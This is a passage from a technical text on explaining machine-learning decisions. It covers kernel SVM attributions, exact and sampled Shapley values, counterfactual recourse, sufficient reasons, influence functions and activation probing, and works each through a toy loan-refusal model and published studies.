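A machine with a Gaussian kernel does not compute such a sum. In the loan machine with three stored applicants, a missed payment raises the score by 2.00 for someone with no other problem, 0.74 for someone with a short history, 0.08 for someone with high debt and 0.03 for someone with both. No single scale can show all four effects. A nomogram for a Gaussian kernel therefore has to either include extra charts for combinations of inputs or approximate the scores. An approximate nomogram should come with a measure of how closely its totals match the machine's scores.

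### Support vectors as examples

The bank could also explain a refusal by pointing to the stored cases. That explanation is easy to follow, but for applicant (1,1,1) the constant contributes 0.52 of the total score of 0.73, so most of her score does not come from her resemblance to refused applicants.

When a machine has thousands of support vectors, whether a few can stand for the rest depends largely on how fast similarity falls with distance. The Gaussian kernel gives a case at distance d a similarity of e^(−γd²), where γ is a setting chosen during training. In *Fast and Accurate Explanations of Distance-Based Classifiers by Uncovering Latent Explanatory Structures*, Bley, Kauffmann and colleagues (2025) tuned support vector machines on 11 datasets, rescaled so that the typical distance between two cases was 1. The best γ was 10 for wine quality and 0.01 for breast cancer.

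Suppose two support vectors have equal weights, but one is at the typical distance and the other is half as far away. With γ = 10, the nearer one counts about 1,800 times as much, so a short list of neighbours may account for nearly the whole sum. With γ = 0.01, it counts less than 1% more, and the score is spread over so many cases that any short list is arbitrary. A developer can check a list by comparing its total contribution with that of all the support vectors.

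Support vectors are also poor examples of their class. Training keeps the cases on or near the boundary, including any on the wrong side of it, and drops the clear-cut ones. The refused applicants on the list would therefore mostly be borderline refusals. This is useful to a developer, who can look up their records and check for wrong labels. An applicant cannot see those records, and even if she could, she would still need to know which inputs make her resemble the people in them.

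### Rewriting the machine as a network

Bley and colleagues get from stored cases to inputs by changing the score. Add up the weighted similarities to the positive support vectors and call the total P, then do the same for the negative ones and call it N. If the machine has no constant, its score is P − N. The rewritten score is

g = (1/γ) · log(P/N)

This is positive exactly when P is larger than N, so every decision stays the same. Bley and colleagues show that g is also the output of a neural network with three layers:

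1. For each pair of one positive and one negative support vector, a linear unit measures how much closer the new case is to the positive one, with an adjustment for their weights.
2. For each negative support vector, a pooling unit takes a smooth version of the maximum over all the positive ones.
3. A last unit takes a smooth version of the minimum over the negative ones.

Roughly, g is positive if, for every stored negative case, some stored positive case is nearer to the case being explained. Layer-wise relevance propagation divides g among the pairs of positive and negative cases, giving most to those that determined the maximum and minimum, and then divides each pair's share among the inputs. The sums simplify, so explaining a case takes about as much computation as running the machine twice.

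A machine with two support vectors shows the effect. The positive support vector is (2,1) and the negative one is (0,0), with equal weights, no constant term and γ = 1. The new case is (3,0). Its squared distance is 2 from the positive support vector and 9 from the negative one, so its original score is e⁻² − e⁻⁹, or about 0.135.

The gradient of this score is about (−0.27, 0.27), which suggests that x1 counts against the positive class. The slope in x1 is negative because increasing x1 moves the case further from (2,1), and similarity decreases with distance. But the case was already much further from (0,0), and no increase in x1 will change the decision.

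The rewritten score is 9 − 2 = 7. On x1, the squared distances are 9 from the negative case and 1 from the positive one, a difference of 8. On x2, they are 0 and 1, a difference of −1. So x1 accounts for the positive decision, while x2 counts slightly against it because its value matches the negative case.

This split depends on a reference point. For these two support vectors, g equals 4·x1 + 2·x2 − 5, and the numbers 8 and −1 come from measuring each input from the midpoint between the support vectors, (1, 0.5). Measured from the origin, they would be 12 and 0. A setting called η moves the reference point from the origin (η = 0) to the midpoint (η = 1). Bley and colleagues recommend η = 0.4 when γ = 1 and the data have their usual scaling. Here that would give 10.4 and −0.4, which add up to 10 instead of 7. The recommendation is based on which settings ranked the inputs best in tests on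 synthetic datasets. With the recommended settings, the numbers are therefore better read as a signed ranking of the inputs than as shares of a total.

The rewriting keeps the decision boundary but not the score. If the new case moves to (30,0), the original score drops to almost 0 because the case no longer resembles any stored case, but the rewritten score rises from 7 to 115. A user who saw only the rewritten score would think the evidence was overwhelming.

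The original and rewritten scores can disagree about the direction of an effect. Bley and colleagues treat a constant as one more support vector, located at the new case itself, so the loan machine's 0.52 joins the refusal side. For an applicant with a missed payment and high debt, a short history lowers the original score from 1.08 to 0.73 but raises the rewritten one from 1.46 to 1.95. The short history divides every similarity by e but leaves the constant unchanged, so P, which includes the constant, shrinks by a smaller proportion than N. A bank that printed the original score beside an explanation of the rewritten one could give the applicant a reason with the wrong sign.

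### How the rewriting fared in removal tests

To compare methods, Bley and colleagues removed inputs one at a time, starting with those ranked most important, and replaced them with values sampled to fit the remaining inputs. They recorded +1 while the machine kept its original decision and −1 once the decision flipped, then averaged these values. A lower average means the method ranked the decisive inputs nearer the top.

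| Dataset | Rewritten machine | Best other method | Largest standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast ultrasound images | 0.040 | 0.185 (deleting one input) | 0.065 |
| Chest X-rays | 0.354 | 0.494 (deleting one input) | 0.039 |
| Diabetes risk | 0.234 | 0.318 (deleting one input) | 0.048 |
| Wine quality | 0.277 | 0.326 (SHAP) | 0.020 |
| Concrete strength | 0.655 | 0.678 (SHAP, integrated gradients) | 0.031 |
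| Breast cancer | 0.503 | 0.505 (several) | 0.036 |
| Real estate | 0.385 | 0.383 (SHAP) | 0.044 |
| Raisins | 0.611 | 0.601 (SHAP) | 0.020 |
| Catalysts | −0.116 | −0.186 (deleting one input) | 0.077 |
| Car evaluation | 0.058 | 0.023 (SHAP) | 0.021 |
| Rice | 0.696 | 0.647 (squared gradient) | 0.016 |

The rewritten machine came first on six datasets, but on two of them its lead was smaller than the standard deviation. It lost by more than the standard deviation on cars and rice. Its clearest wins came where γ was 3 or more, which is where the original machine's score flattens out most between the stored cases.

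Some of the methods it was compared with had short runs. SHAP used 10 random orders of removal, and integrated gradients used 10 steps. SHAP's estimate for each of an image's 784 pixels therefore rested on ten measurements, and a longer run might have done better. Short runs cannot explain the whole gap, because deleting one input at a time involves no sampling and still did clearly worse on both sets of images.

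Another comparison in the same paper suggests that part of the gain comes from rewriting the score. Multiplying each input by its slope gave better rankings on every dataset when the slopes came from the rewritten score instead of the original one. Relevance propagation improved the rankings further. Bley and colleagues did not compute Shapley values for the rewritten score, so it is unclear how much of the remaining advantage comes from the propagation rule. The test also counts only flipped decisions, so it suits explanations of the boundary but is of little use for judging explanations of a machine whose users rank people by score.

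Bley and colleagues also applied the method to white wines. In a machine with a very small γ, the relations between chemistry and taste were nearly linear. In one with a larger γ, moderate sugar gave the best rating in wines low in chloride, while more sugar always lowered the rating of saltier wines. Both explanations may be faithful to their machines, but deciding which one describes the wine takes outside evidence, such as the research they cite on how sugar affects the taste of salt.

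### Exact Shapley values for Gaussian kernels

The Gaussian kernel is a product of factors, one per input, which makes exact Shapley values practical to compute. *Calculation of exact Shapley values for explaining support vector machine models* (Mastropietro, Feldmann and Bajorath, 2023) uses this structure in SVERAD, a method for inputs that record whether a feature is present or absent. When SVERAD compares a case with a support vector, it gives one value to every feature that both have and another to every feature that only one has, so it can count features instead of listing coalitions. It then multiplies the results by the support vectors' weights and adds them up. The computation time grows at most with the square of the number of inputs.

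The paper's example compares the cases (1,0,0,1,0) and (1,0,1,1,1), which share two features, differ on two and both lack one. Each difference multiplies the similarity by e^(−1/2), giving e⁻¹, or 0.368. SVERAD assigns 0.25 to each shared feature and about −0.066 to each differing one, and these four values add up to 0.368.

The 0.25 comes from SVERAD's value of 0 for the empty coalition, not from the kernel. A coalition here is the set of features that the comparison takes into account. A comparison on one shared feature gives 1, so a shared feature adds 1 when it comes first. When it comes later, it adds 0 because it leaves the distance unchanged. Each of the four features comes first in a quarter of the orders, so a shared feature adds 0.25 on average.

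*Amortized Linear-time Exact Shapley Value for Product-Kernel Methods* (Mohammadi, Chau and Muandet, 2025) instead removes a feature by replacing its factor with 1, so a comparison with no features has a value of 1 and a feature that both cases share gets no credit. This method also works on inputs that are not yes-or-no. A third option is to fill in missing features from a baseline, as KernelSHAP does. The table applies all three methods to the same pair of cases, using for the third a baseline in which every feature of the first case is absent.

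| Treatment of missing features | Each shared feature | Each differing feature | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop them, with the empty coalition worth 0 | 0.25 | −0.066 | 0.368 |
| Drop them, with the empty coalition worth 1 | 0 | −0.316 | −0.632 |
| Fill them in from a blank case | 0.116 | 0 | 0.233 |

The first row is the second with 0.25 added for each of the four features, which raises the total by 1. In general, SVERAD's convention divides an extra 1 equally among the features that at least one of the two cases has. Oddly, this can give features that differ positive credit for making the cases similar. Suppose two molecules share 20 features and differ on 60, with γ = 0.005, so that their similarity is 0.74. SVERAD gives each shared feature 0.0125 and each differing feature 0.0082. Without the convention, each differing feature would get −0.0043.

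Much of this effect cancels in a complete machine. Training a standard support vector machine with a constant forces the signed weights to add up to 0, as 1.20, 1.20 and −2.40 do in the loan machine, so the convention largely subtracts for the negative support vectors what it adds for the positive ones. For applicant (1,1,1) the effect cancels exactly, and SVERAD and the method of Mohammadi and colleagues both give (0.24, 0.24, −0.28). Some of the effect remains when support vectors have different numbers of features.

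These numbers add up to 0.21, the difference between her score of 0.73 and the constant of 0.52. The starting point is therefore the constant alone, before any comparisons are made, and it already gives a refusal. Ordinary Shapley values that start from the approved applicant (0,0,0) are (0.81, 0.81, 0.10). Both sets are exact, but a short history counts against refusal in the first and towards it in the second.

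Exact calculation can also be slow when there are thousands of inputs. In a test on 100 texts with 5,000 inputs each, *QuadraSHAP* (2026) reports that the method of Mohammadi and colleagues returned no result within 300 seconds per text. A faster calculation of the same values, with a guaranteed limit on its numerical error, took between 1.5 and 24 seconds on an ordinary processor.

### Why exact and sampled values disagree

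Mastropietro and colleagues trained a support vector machine and a random forest to distinguish 287 compounds that bind to a particular receptor from 287 random compounds. Each compound had 5,487 yes-or-no inputs. The support vector machine was right 93% of the time and the random forest 92%. These are the median correlations between the methods' attributions.

| Comparison | Correlation |
|---|---|
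| Machine: SVERAD and KernelSHAP | 0.12 |
| Forest: TreeSHAP and KernelSHAP | 0.99 |
| KernelSHAP on the machine and KernelSHAP on the forest | 0.75 |
| KernelSHAP on the machine and TreeSHAP on the forest | 0.76 |
| SVERAD on the machine and TreeSHAP on the forest | −0.04 |

They conclude that KernelSHAP approximates the machine's Shapley values badly and that people should use exact ones. The fourth row makes this hard to accept. KernelSHAP's values for the machine have a correlation of 0.76 with TreeSHAP's values for the forest, which are computed exactly, without sampling. KernelSHAP's values could hardly correlate this well if they were mostly sampling error. A small test also casts doubt on the conclusion, because SVERAD and KernelSHAP had a correlation of only 0.72 even with 15 inputs, which give 32,768 coalitions, few enough to sample well.

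A more likely cause is that the two methods handle missing features differently. KernelSHAP filled them in from 100 training compounds, while SVERAD dropped them from the comparison. The value assigned to the empty coalition seems to matter less. Mastropietro and colleagues found a correlation of 0.36 when they explained single similarities between compounds, where this value has its full effect, and an even lower correlation for the complete machine, where much of the effect cancels. This is only an indication, because the two tests also differed in other ways, including the value of γ. Running KernelSHAP with features dropped as in SVERAD would show whether the handling of missing features is the cause.

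The same doubt applies to claims about what different models learn. *Differences in learning characteristics between support vector machine and random forest models* (Siemers and Bajorath, 2023) compared random forests with support vector machines that used the Tanimoto kernel, a measure of chemical similarity. With enough training data, both reached a median balanced accuracy of about 98% and made almost indistinguishable predictions. But exact Shapley values showed that features missing from a compound often helped the random forest classify it correctly, and helped the support vector machine much less.

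The two models may well work differently, as the refusal network and the loan machine do. But part of the contrast may come from the explanation methods, because the forest's values were shares of a probability and the support vector machine's were shares of a distance from the boundary. When Mastropietro and colleagues ran KernelSHAP on both models, the attributions were fairly similar.

Lamens and Bajorath, who found close agreement between Shapley programs only on random forests, also compared attributions across types of model. KernelSHAP's values for the neural networks correlated at 0.76 and 0.74 with its values for the two kinds of support vector machine. The programs designed for particular models agreed weakly with one another or not at all. KernelSHAP assigned 90% of the total attribution to less than a fifth of the features, while SVERAD spread the same share over about 60% of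 them. SVERAD still generally identified more key features with large values than KernelSHAP did, and many of its other features contributed little.

To measure faithfulness, they flipped each compound's features one at a time and correlated the change in the prediction with the feature's attribution. No method did best on every group of features. All of them did fairly well on features present in active compounds. On features absent from active compounds, the two exact methods for support vector machines had strong correlations and KernelSHAP had weaker ones. On features present in inactive compounds, SVERAD's correlations ranged from positive to negative.

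This test favours attributions that predict the effect of a single change, which Shapley values are not meant to do. Lamens and Bajorath advise running one general and one model-specific method and comparing the results. The comparison can warn of problems, but it is hard to interpret unless both methods divide the same output among the features and treat missing features the same way.

### Separating single effects from joint ones

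All of these methods explain one case at a time. *Structural interpretability in SVMs with truncated orthogonal polynomial kernels* (Soto-Larrosa, Torrado and Huertas, 2026) instead describes a complete machine by measuring how much of its function depends on individual inputs and how much on combinations of them. The method requires a kernel built from polynomials up to a chosen degree. The score is then a constant plus a finite sum of known terms, some involving one input and others a product of several. The coefficient of each term can be calculated exactly from the support vectors and their weights, without retraining.

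The squares of the coefficients add up to a measure of the function's complexity, which training is designed to keep small. Dividing a term's squared coefficient by this total gives that term's share of it. To test this, Soto-Larrosa and colleagues trained four machines on artificial data with two inputs, using a different rule to label the data for each machine.

| Rule that produced the labels | Share of single-input terms | Share of joint terms |
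|---|---|---|
| Straight-line effects of x1 and x2 | 81.44% | 18.56% |
| Curved effect of x1, straight-line effect of x2 | 99.55% | 0.45% |
| Separate effects plus a product | 73.67% | 26.33% |
| Product of x1 and x2 only | 0.20% | 99.80% |

All four machines have a test accuracy of 90%, but only because the researchers selected and labelled the test cases after training to produce that figure. The experiment shows that the shares can distinguish machines with equal accuracy, but not how often such machines differ this much. In the first row, the rule had no joint effect, yet a joint effect accounts for nearly a fifth of the machine's complexity. The shares therefore describe the machine, not the process that generated the data.

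In a second experiment, Soto-Larrosa and colleagues trained machines with five different polynomial kernels on the same points, which formed two interleaved spirals. Test accuracy was between 97% and 99%, while the share of joint terms ranged from 70% to 87%. They treat the variation in this share as a difference in internal structure, but part of it may come from the measure itself, because each kernel defines its own terms.

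The choice of kernel can greatly change how much of a function counts as joint. The function x1·x2 counts as 100% joint with any of the three symmetric kernels, but as 36% joint and 64% single-input with one of the asymmetric kernels, whose terms are centred on an input value of −1/3 instead of 0. This is because when x2 averages −1/3, raising x1 alone changes the average product. Comparing shares is therefore safest between machines that use the same kernel.

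The number of terms also grows quickly. Six inputs with polynomials up to degree 5 give 46,656 coefficients, and twenty inputs with degree 2 give about 3.5 billion. The method does not apply to a Gaussian machine that is already in use. Mohammadi and colleagues provide an exact split for that case, with one component for every subset of the inputs, but twenty inputs have more than a million subsets. An analyst with that many inputs would have to choose in advance which combinations to look at.

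## Counterfactuals, sufficient reasons and influential training cases

Giving each input a score does not answer every question about a decision. A refused applicant may ask what would have got her the loan, or which facts about her were enough for the refusal. A developer may ask which training cases led the model to refuse her.

### Searching for a counterfactual

Training a model means holding the cases fixed and adjusting the weights. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, reverse this. They hold the weights fixed and adjust the case x′ to minimise

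λ·(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

where x is the person's actual data, y′ is the score she wants and d measures how far x′ is from x. The software raises λ until the score is close enough to y′.

A search that follows the slopes of this formula can fail. At applicant (1,1,1), the refusal network's slopes for the missed payment and the debt are both 0, so a search that starts there changes only her short credit history. To get her approved, it would have to push that input below −1.67, which is meaningless for a yes-or-no input. Wachter and colleagues therefore run the search from several random starting points and restrict inputs to allowed values. Here there are only eight possible applicants, so we can try them all. The network approves only (0,0,0) and (0,0,1), and the second is closer to (1,1,1), so the smallest change that reverses her refusal is to remove both the missed payment and the debt.

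The choice of distance measure can affect a counterfactual as much as the model does. Wachter and colleagues trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades from their earlier grade average, entrance exam score and race. For one Black student with a grade average of 3.3 and an exam score of 28.0, the network predicted below-average grades. The table shows the nearest changes that would give this student an average prediction.

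| Distance | Grade average | Exam score | Race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared differences | 5.3 | 28.9 | white |
| Squared differences, adjusted for each input's spread | 3.4 | 33.4 | white |
| Absolute differences, adjusted for each input's spread | 3.3 | 33.5 | white |

The first distance treats one grade point as equal to one exam point, although grades vary far less, so it produces an unrealistic grade average. Wachter and colleagues prefer the third, which divides each absolute difference by the input's median absolute deviation. This distance tends to produce counterfactuals that change few inputs, which makes them easier to communicate.

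Race changes in all three rows, which shows that this student's prediction depends on it. A counterfactual that leaves race unchanged would not show that the prediction is independent of race, because it describes only one way to get a different prediction, and race could still matter in another. An auditor should therefore let race vary in the search, while someone advising the student should hold fixed race and anything else the student cannot change.

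### When several counterfactuals are valid

Suppose another bank refuses only applicants who have both a missed payment and high debt. Clearing either one would get applicant (1,1,1) her loan, so the two counterfactuals are equally close and equally true. If the bank reports only the debt, she may spend years paying it off when settling the missed payment would have been enough. Wachter and colleagues therefore recommend giving people several different counterfactuals, which can be found by starting the search from different random points.

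A counterfactual can also help someone contest a decision. An applicant who has never missed a payment will learn from "you would have got the loan with no missed payment" that the bank's records are wrong. Wachter and colleagues treat the inputs as independent, which is reasonable for contesting a decision, since an error in one record need not affect another. It is less reasonable for giving advice. In one of their counterfactuals, a woman's predicted diabetes risk would be 0.51 if her insulin level were 154.3, but she cannot change her insulin level without changing anything else about her body.

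### Counterfactuals without support in the data

For a photograph, the same search may find a change to the pixels that flips the label but is invisible to people. Researchers call such changes adversarial perturbations and study them as attacks. The altered image is a true counterfactual, but it gives a viewer no usable reason for the label.

In *The Dangers of Post-hoc Interpretability*, Laugel, Lesot and colleagues (2019) looked for a similar problem in tabular data. They call a counterfactual justified if a continuous path connects it to a correctly classified training case without the model's decision changing along the way. An unjustified counterfactual lies in an isolated region where the model gives the desired answer but there is no correctly classified training case. For each test case, they sampled points no farther away than the nearest correctly classified training case of the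 other class, and checked whether any lay in such a region.

Depending on the dataset and model, between 29% and 81% of test cases had at least one unjustified counterfactual nearby. On the Boston housing data, the figure was 63% for a random forest and 29% for a support vector machine with a Gaussian kernel. A user would receive an unjustified counterfactual less often than this. On the reoffending data, where the figure was 81%, only 27% of the counterfactuals around an average case were unjustified. Laugel and colleagues then ran three counterfactual methods on the cases most at risk, and 94% to 98% of the results on the reoffending data were justified. The lowest share was 63%, on the iris data.

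Justification is also a weak requirement. A linear model has no isolated pockets, so if it correctly classifies at least one training case in the desired class, all its counterfactuals are justified, even one that describes an approved applicant with a negative age. A developer should therefore also check how far a counterfactual is from real cases.

### What happens when the bank retrains its model

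A counterfactual describes the model that made the decision, but an applicant may need months to act on the counterfactual, and the model may be replaced in that time. Rawal, Kamar and Lakkaraju (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse in the Wild*, trained models on one dataset, generated counterfactuals, and trained new models on a changed version of the data. The table gives the share of counterfactuals from Wachter and colleagues' method that the new model rejected.

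| Model | Bail decisions, 1978 to 1980 | School grades, Jordan to Kuwait | German credit, before and after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear support vector machine | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Smaller neural network | 91% | 50% | no counterfactuals found |
| Larger neural network | 0.1% | 30% | 0% |

With another counterfactual method, the support vector machine's figures were 3%, 90% and 100%, so neither the type of model nor the method predicts the failures. The school data covered only about 125 pupils in each country, and replacing one country's pupils with another's is a bigger change than most banks would make. But the bail result came from two sets of more than 8,000 records each, collected two years apart.

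Even retraining on identical data can invalidate a counterfactual. Kostrzewa and Zięba (2026), in *Robust to Which Model Change?*, tested the same counterfactuals against eight kinds of change to a neural network. On breast cancer data, 96% of the counterfactuals from Wachter and colleagues' method remained valid after small random changes to the network's parameters, but only 50% did after retraining on the same data from a different random start. Across the study, new random starts changed 4.57% of predictions on ordinary test cases. Counterfactuals fail more often because the method seeks the smallest change that reverses the decision, which puts them close to the decision boundary, where a slight shift in the boundary can reverse the decision again.

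For the same reason, a counterfactual can fail if the applicant falls slightly short of the target. *A Probabilistic Consensus-Driven Approach for Robust Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) distinguishes this problem from changes to the model. Moving the target further past the boundary helps with both. In Kostrzewa and Zięba's tests, a method called RobX did this by moving towards training cases for which the model also approves similar cases. At least 99.4% of its counterfactuals remained valid under each kind of change on each dataset, but its more cautious setting also required the largest changes of any method. A bank could instead give applicants the easier advice and promise to honour it for a fixed period, though the promise would be expensive if people could follow the advice without becoming more likely to repay.

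### Changing the score without changing the person

Avasarala, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse*, give the example of someone who opens dummy credit card accounts. This raises her credit score without improving her ability to repay. The counterfactual is true of the model, but a bank that recommended it would teach applicants to fool its system.

Such advice can also destroy the pattern it relies on. König, Fokkema and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations*, imagine a company that screens software engineers by their degrees and their activity on the code-sharing site GitHub. A degree is a cause of skill, and GitHub activity is an effect. If the company advises rejected applicants to be more active on GitHub, many may use programs that post automatically. Activity then stops indicating skill and a retrained model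 no longer uses it, so the applicants who followed the advice face rejection again.

König and colleagues simulated this with a model that decided college admissions by predicting first-year grades. After the college refitted its model, the acceptance rate of people who had followed standard counterfactuals fell by nearly 80%. It did not fall for people who had followed the method introduced in *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)* (König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup, 2022), which recommends the lowest-effort action likely to make the person actually qualified. The researchers had set up the simulation so that changing an effect took less effort than changing a cause, so the result shows that the problem can be severe but does not estimate how common it is.

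Advice to change only causes can fail too. In another of König and colleagues' examples, a company rejects exactly the applicants who have neither a degree nor GitHub activity, and tells them to get a degree. Of earlier applicants with degrees, 55% were qualified, but only 18% of the rejected applicants who then get one are, because they tend to lack other qualities the company cannot observe. Once these people make up a fifth of the data, the share of degree-holders who are qualified drops to about 43%, and the retrained model rejects them all. König and colleagues show that this cannot happen under certain assumptions about how the inputs arise, but a bank would need a causal model of its applicants to know whether those assumptions hold.

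### Which facts were enough for the decision

A sufficient reason is a set of the case's own input values that guarantees the decision whatever the other inputs are, and from which no value can be removed without losing that guarantee. The refusal of (1,1,1) has two sufficient reasons, the missed payment alone and the high debt alone.

A counterfactual must change at least one value in every sufficient reason, because the decision cannot change while all the values in any one sufficient reason stay the same. This is why applicant (1,1,1) must fix both problems. At the bank that refuses only people with both, the missed payment and the debt together form the single sufficient reason, so changing either is enough.

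To find a sufficient reason, a program can delete values one at a time:

1. Start with all the values of the case.
2. Drop one value, and ask a solver whether any input that keeps the remaining values would get a different decision.
3. If there is no such input, leave the value out. If there is one, put the value back.
4. Do this once for every value.

For (1,1,1), the program might drop the missed payment first. High debt and short history still guarantee refusal, so it leaves the missed payment out. It then drops the debt, but the solver finds that the network approves (0,0,1), so the program puts the debt back. Finally, it drops short history, because high debt guarantees refusal without it, and returns high debt alone. If it had dropped the debt first, it would have returned the missed payment alone.

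The order in which values are tested for removal can also affect the length of the reason. If a bank refuses anyone with a missed payment, and anyone with both high debt and a short history, an applicant with all three will be refused. Removing the missed payment first leaves high debt and a short history as the reason. Neither of these can then be removed, although the missed payment alone would have been sufficient.

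### Solvers for support vector machines and neural networks

*Logic-based Explanations for Linear Support Vector Classifiers with Reject Option* (Rocha Filho, Rocha and colleagues, 2024) applies this procedure to linear support vector machines that can leave a case undecided. If the score falls between two thresholds, the case is referred to a specialist. To explain a positive decision, the solver checks whether the score could drop to the upper threshold or below. To explain a referral, it checks both whether the score could rise above the upper threshold and whether it could fall below the lower one. These checks are linear programming problems, which computers solve quickly.

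One of their examples, which does not use referrals, shows how a sufficient reason can differ from a list of contributions. The score is 0.05 − 0.8·x1 + 2·x2, both inputs lie between 0 and 1, and a positive score gives the positive class. When x1 = 0.0526 and x2 = 0.3, x2 adds 0.6 to the score and x1 subtracts 0.04. Yet the value of x1 is the sufficient reason, because it keeps the deduction small enough that the score stays just above 0 even if x2 falls to 0. The value of x2 is not sufficient, because the score falls to −0.15 if x1 rises to 1.

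Rocha Filho and colleagues compared their method with Anchors, which estimates its guarantees from samples, on six datasets. The largest had 60 inputs taken from sonar readings. On that dataset, the solver took an average of 0.86 seconds to explain a positive decision, and Anchors took 246 seconds. But the explanations of referrals contained 56 of the 60 inputs on average, so they would hardly save a specialist any work. A referral depends on the score staying between two limits, and letting even a few inputs vary can move the score past one of them.

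Neural networks are harder because a solver may have to consider every ReLU unit both on and off. The refusal network has one such unit, so each check needs at most two linear problems. Each further unit can double that number, as it can double the paths in an exact tree, but solvers can skip many combinations when the allowed inputs settle whether a unit is on or off. Each value the program drops widens the range of allowed inputs and leaves fewer units settled, so the checks tend to get slower as the program proceeds. A 224 by 224 pixel colour photograph would also require about 150,000 checks, one for each number in the image. If the solver runs out of time on a check, the program can keep that value. The guarantee still holds, but the explanation may be longer than necessary.

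Linear programming does not work directly for a Gaussian kernel either, because similarity falls along a curve as distance grows. Rocha Filho and colleagues leave nonlinear machines to future work. The small loan machine needs no solver because it makes the same decisions as the refusal network and so has the same sufficient reasons.

### Guarantees over impossible inputs

In Rocha Filho and colleagues' method, the guarantee covers every combination of values within each input's range, including combinations that never occur. The solver might keep an applicant's age in an explanation only because the model would decide differently for an 18-year-old with 30 years of employment. The guarantee still holds, but the explanation is longer than it would need to be if it covered only real applicants.

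Telling the solver which combinations are possible changes what the explanation is about. Suppose that everyone with a short credit history also has high debt. The approved applicant (0,0,1) then cannot exist, and a short history becomes a sufficient reason for refusal, although it never affects the network's decision. Shapley values computed with conditional averages give credit to unused inputs for the same reason. A developer who wants to know what the model does should let the solver use all combinations. An analyst who wants to know which applicants the bank will refuse can restrict it to possible ones, but the guarantee will not cover an applicant wrongly ruled out as impossible.

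### Which training cases mattered

The direct way to measure a training case's influence is to remove it, retrain the model and compare the outputs. This takes a separate training run for every case. In 2017 the computer scientists Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang proposed estimating the result without retraining, using influence functions, a tool from statistics. For a model with parameters θ trained on n cases, removing case z changes the score of case x by approximately

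(1/n) · ∇f(x)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · ∇L(z)

Here ∇L(z) is the slope of the model's error on z with respect to each parameter, which measures how strongly z pulls on the parameters. H describes how sharply the average training error curves around θ, and multiplying by the inverse of H converts that pull into a movement of the parameters. The slope ∇f(x) then converts the movement into a change in the score.

Suppose a bank predicts the loss on its next loan by averaging the losses on five past loans, which were 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10 thousand euros. The prediction is 4. With squared error, the formula estimates that removing the largest loss would change the prediction by (4 − 10)/5, or −1.2. The true change is −1.5, because the other four losses average 2.5. The estimate is off because the formula treats removing a whole case as a very small change. This error shrinks as the data grow, and with 1,000 loans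 it would be only 0.1%.

Even an exact measure of influence can miss a case's importance. Suppose the data for the loan machine included two identical refused applicants (1,0,0). Removing either one would leave the machine unchanged, because the other would keep the boundary in the same place, so each has an influence of exactly 0. If the bank removed both and retrained, the machine would give a new applicant (1,0,0) a score of −0.37 and approve her. Removing training cases one at a time misses their joint effects, just as deleting inputs one at a time does.

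Deep networks violate the formula's assumption that training has reached the bottom of a bowl-shaped error surface. Their error surfaces have many low points and nearly flat directions, and people often stop training early. In a perfectly flat direction H has no inverse, so software usually adds a small constant to the curvature. The result can depend mostly on that constant. For a curvature of 0.001, adding 0.001 multiplies the pull by 500, while adding 0.1 multiplies it by about 10. H also becomes too large to handle in full as networks grow. It has about 885,000 entries for the network that predicted law students' grades, which had 941 weights, and would have 100 trillion for a network with ten million weights. Programs for large networks therefore also approximate H.

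Retraining a deep network does not give a single correct answer to compare with the estimate, either. Changing only the random start changed 4.57% of the test predictions of Kostrzewa and Zięba's networks, and removing one case from thousands may well have a smaller effect. Suppose a score varies between random starts with a standard deviation of 0.05, and removing a case lowers it by 0.005 on average. The difference would reach twice its standard error only after about 800 training runs with the case and 800 without it. Using the same random starts for both sets may reduce this number.

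The effect of removing a group of cases is easier to test because it is usually larger. A developer can remove the 100 cases with the highest estimated influence on a wrong decision, retrain several times, and compare the results with those from removing 100 cases at random. If the two sets of results look alike, the ranking has not identified the cases behind the error. If they differ clearly, the developer can check the 100 records for wrong labels.

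## Reading a neural network's activations and its own explanations

Removing training cases and retraining shows where a network's behaviour came from, but not what the finished network does with a new case. A developer with access to the network's internals can look at its activations, the numbers its units produce for a particular input. The refusal network has one hidden unit, whose activation is 0 for applicant (1,1,1) and 1 for an applicant with neither a missed payment nor high debt. A large language model produces millions of activations for a single paragraph, few of which a reader can interpret unaided. Some tools translate activations into words. Anyone can also ask a language model to give its reasons in words.

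### Probes and concept vectors

A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a property of the input from the activations of one layer. On the refusal network, a probe could predict a missed payment whenever the hidden unit is 0. It would be wrong for two of the eight possible applicants, those with high debt but no missed payment. No probe on this unit could predict a short credit history better than guessing, because the unit doesn't receive that input.

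An accurate probe shows that information is present in the activations, but the network may not use it. Suppose the bank's network had a second hidden unit that copied the applicant's sex and had an outgoing weight of 0. A probe could read sex from that unit perfectly, yet the unit would never affect a score. Lyu and colleagues cite Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy, who found that language models also encode linguistic features irrelevant to the task. An auditor whose probe detects sex or race therefore has a reason to investigate further, but has not yet shown that the model uses either.

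Concept vectors go a step further by measuring how the output responds. The computer scientist Been Kim and her colleagues introduced the best-known method, TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors), in 2018. To find out whether stripes matter to a network that recognises zebras, a developer would do the following:

1. Collect pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures.
2. Train a linear classifier to tell the two sets apart from their activations at one layer. The direction in which the classifier's score rises fastest is the concept vector for stripes.
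3. For each zebra photograph, compute the slope of the "zebra" score along that direction.
4. Report the share of photographs for which the slope is positive.
5. Repeat this with other random pictures, and compare the results with those for vectors trained on two random sets.

The last step matters because a layer may have thousands of units, so a linear classifier can nearly always separate two small sets of pictures, even when the grouping is meaningless.

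On the refusal network, the concept "neither missed payment nor high debt" points towards a higher output of the hidden unit. The refusal score has a slope of −1 in that direction for every applicant, so the concept always counts against refusal. Measuring the slope after the ReLU avoids the flat stretch that gave applicant (1,1,1) slopes of 0 for her missed payment and debt. But the TCAV score only counts how often the slope is positive, so a concept with a tiny positive effect on every photograph scores 100%.

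### Changing activations to test whether the network uses them

A more direct test is to change an activation and let the network finish its calculation. In a common version, activation patching, the new value comes from a run on another input. Copying the hidden unit's output from the run for applicant (0,0,1) into the run for applicant (1,1,1) changes it from 0 to 1, which lowers the score from 1.3 to 0.3, and the bank grants the loan. Patching the unit that copies the applicant's sex would change nothing.

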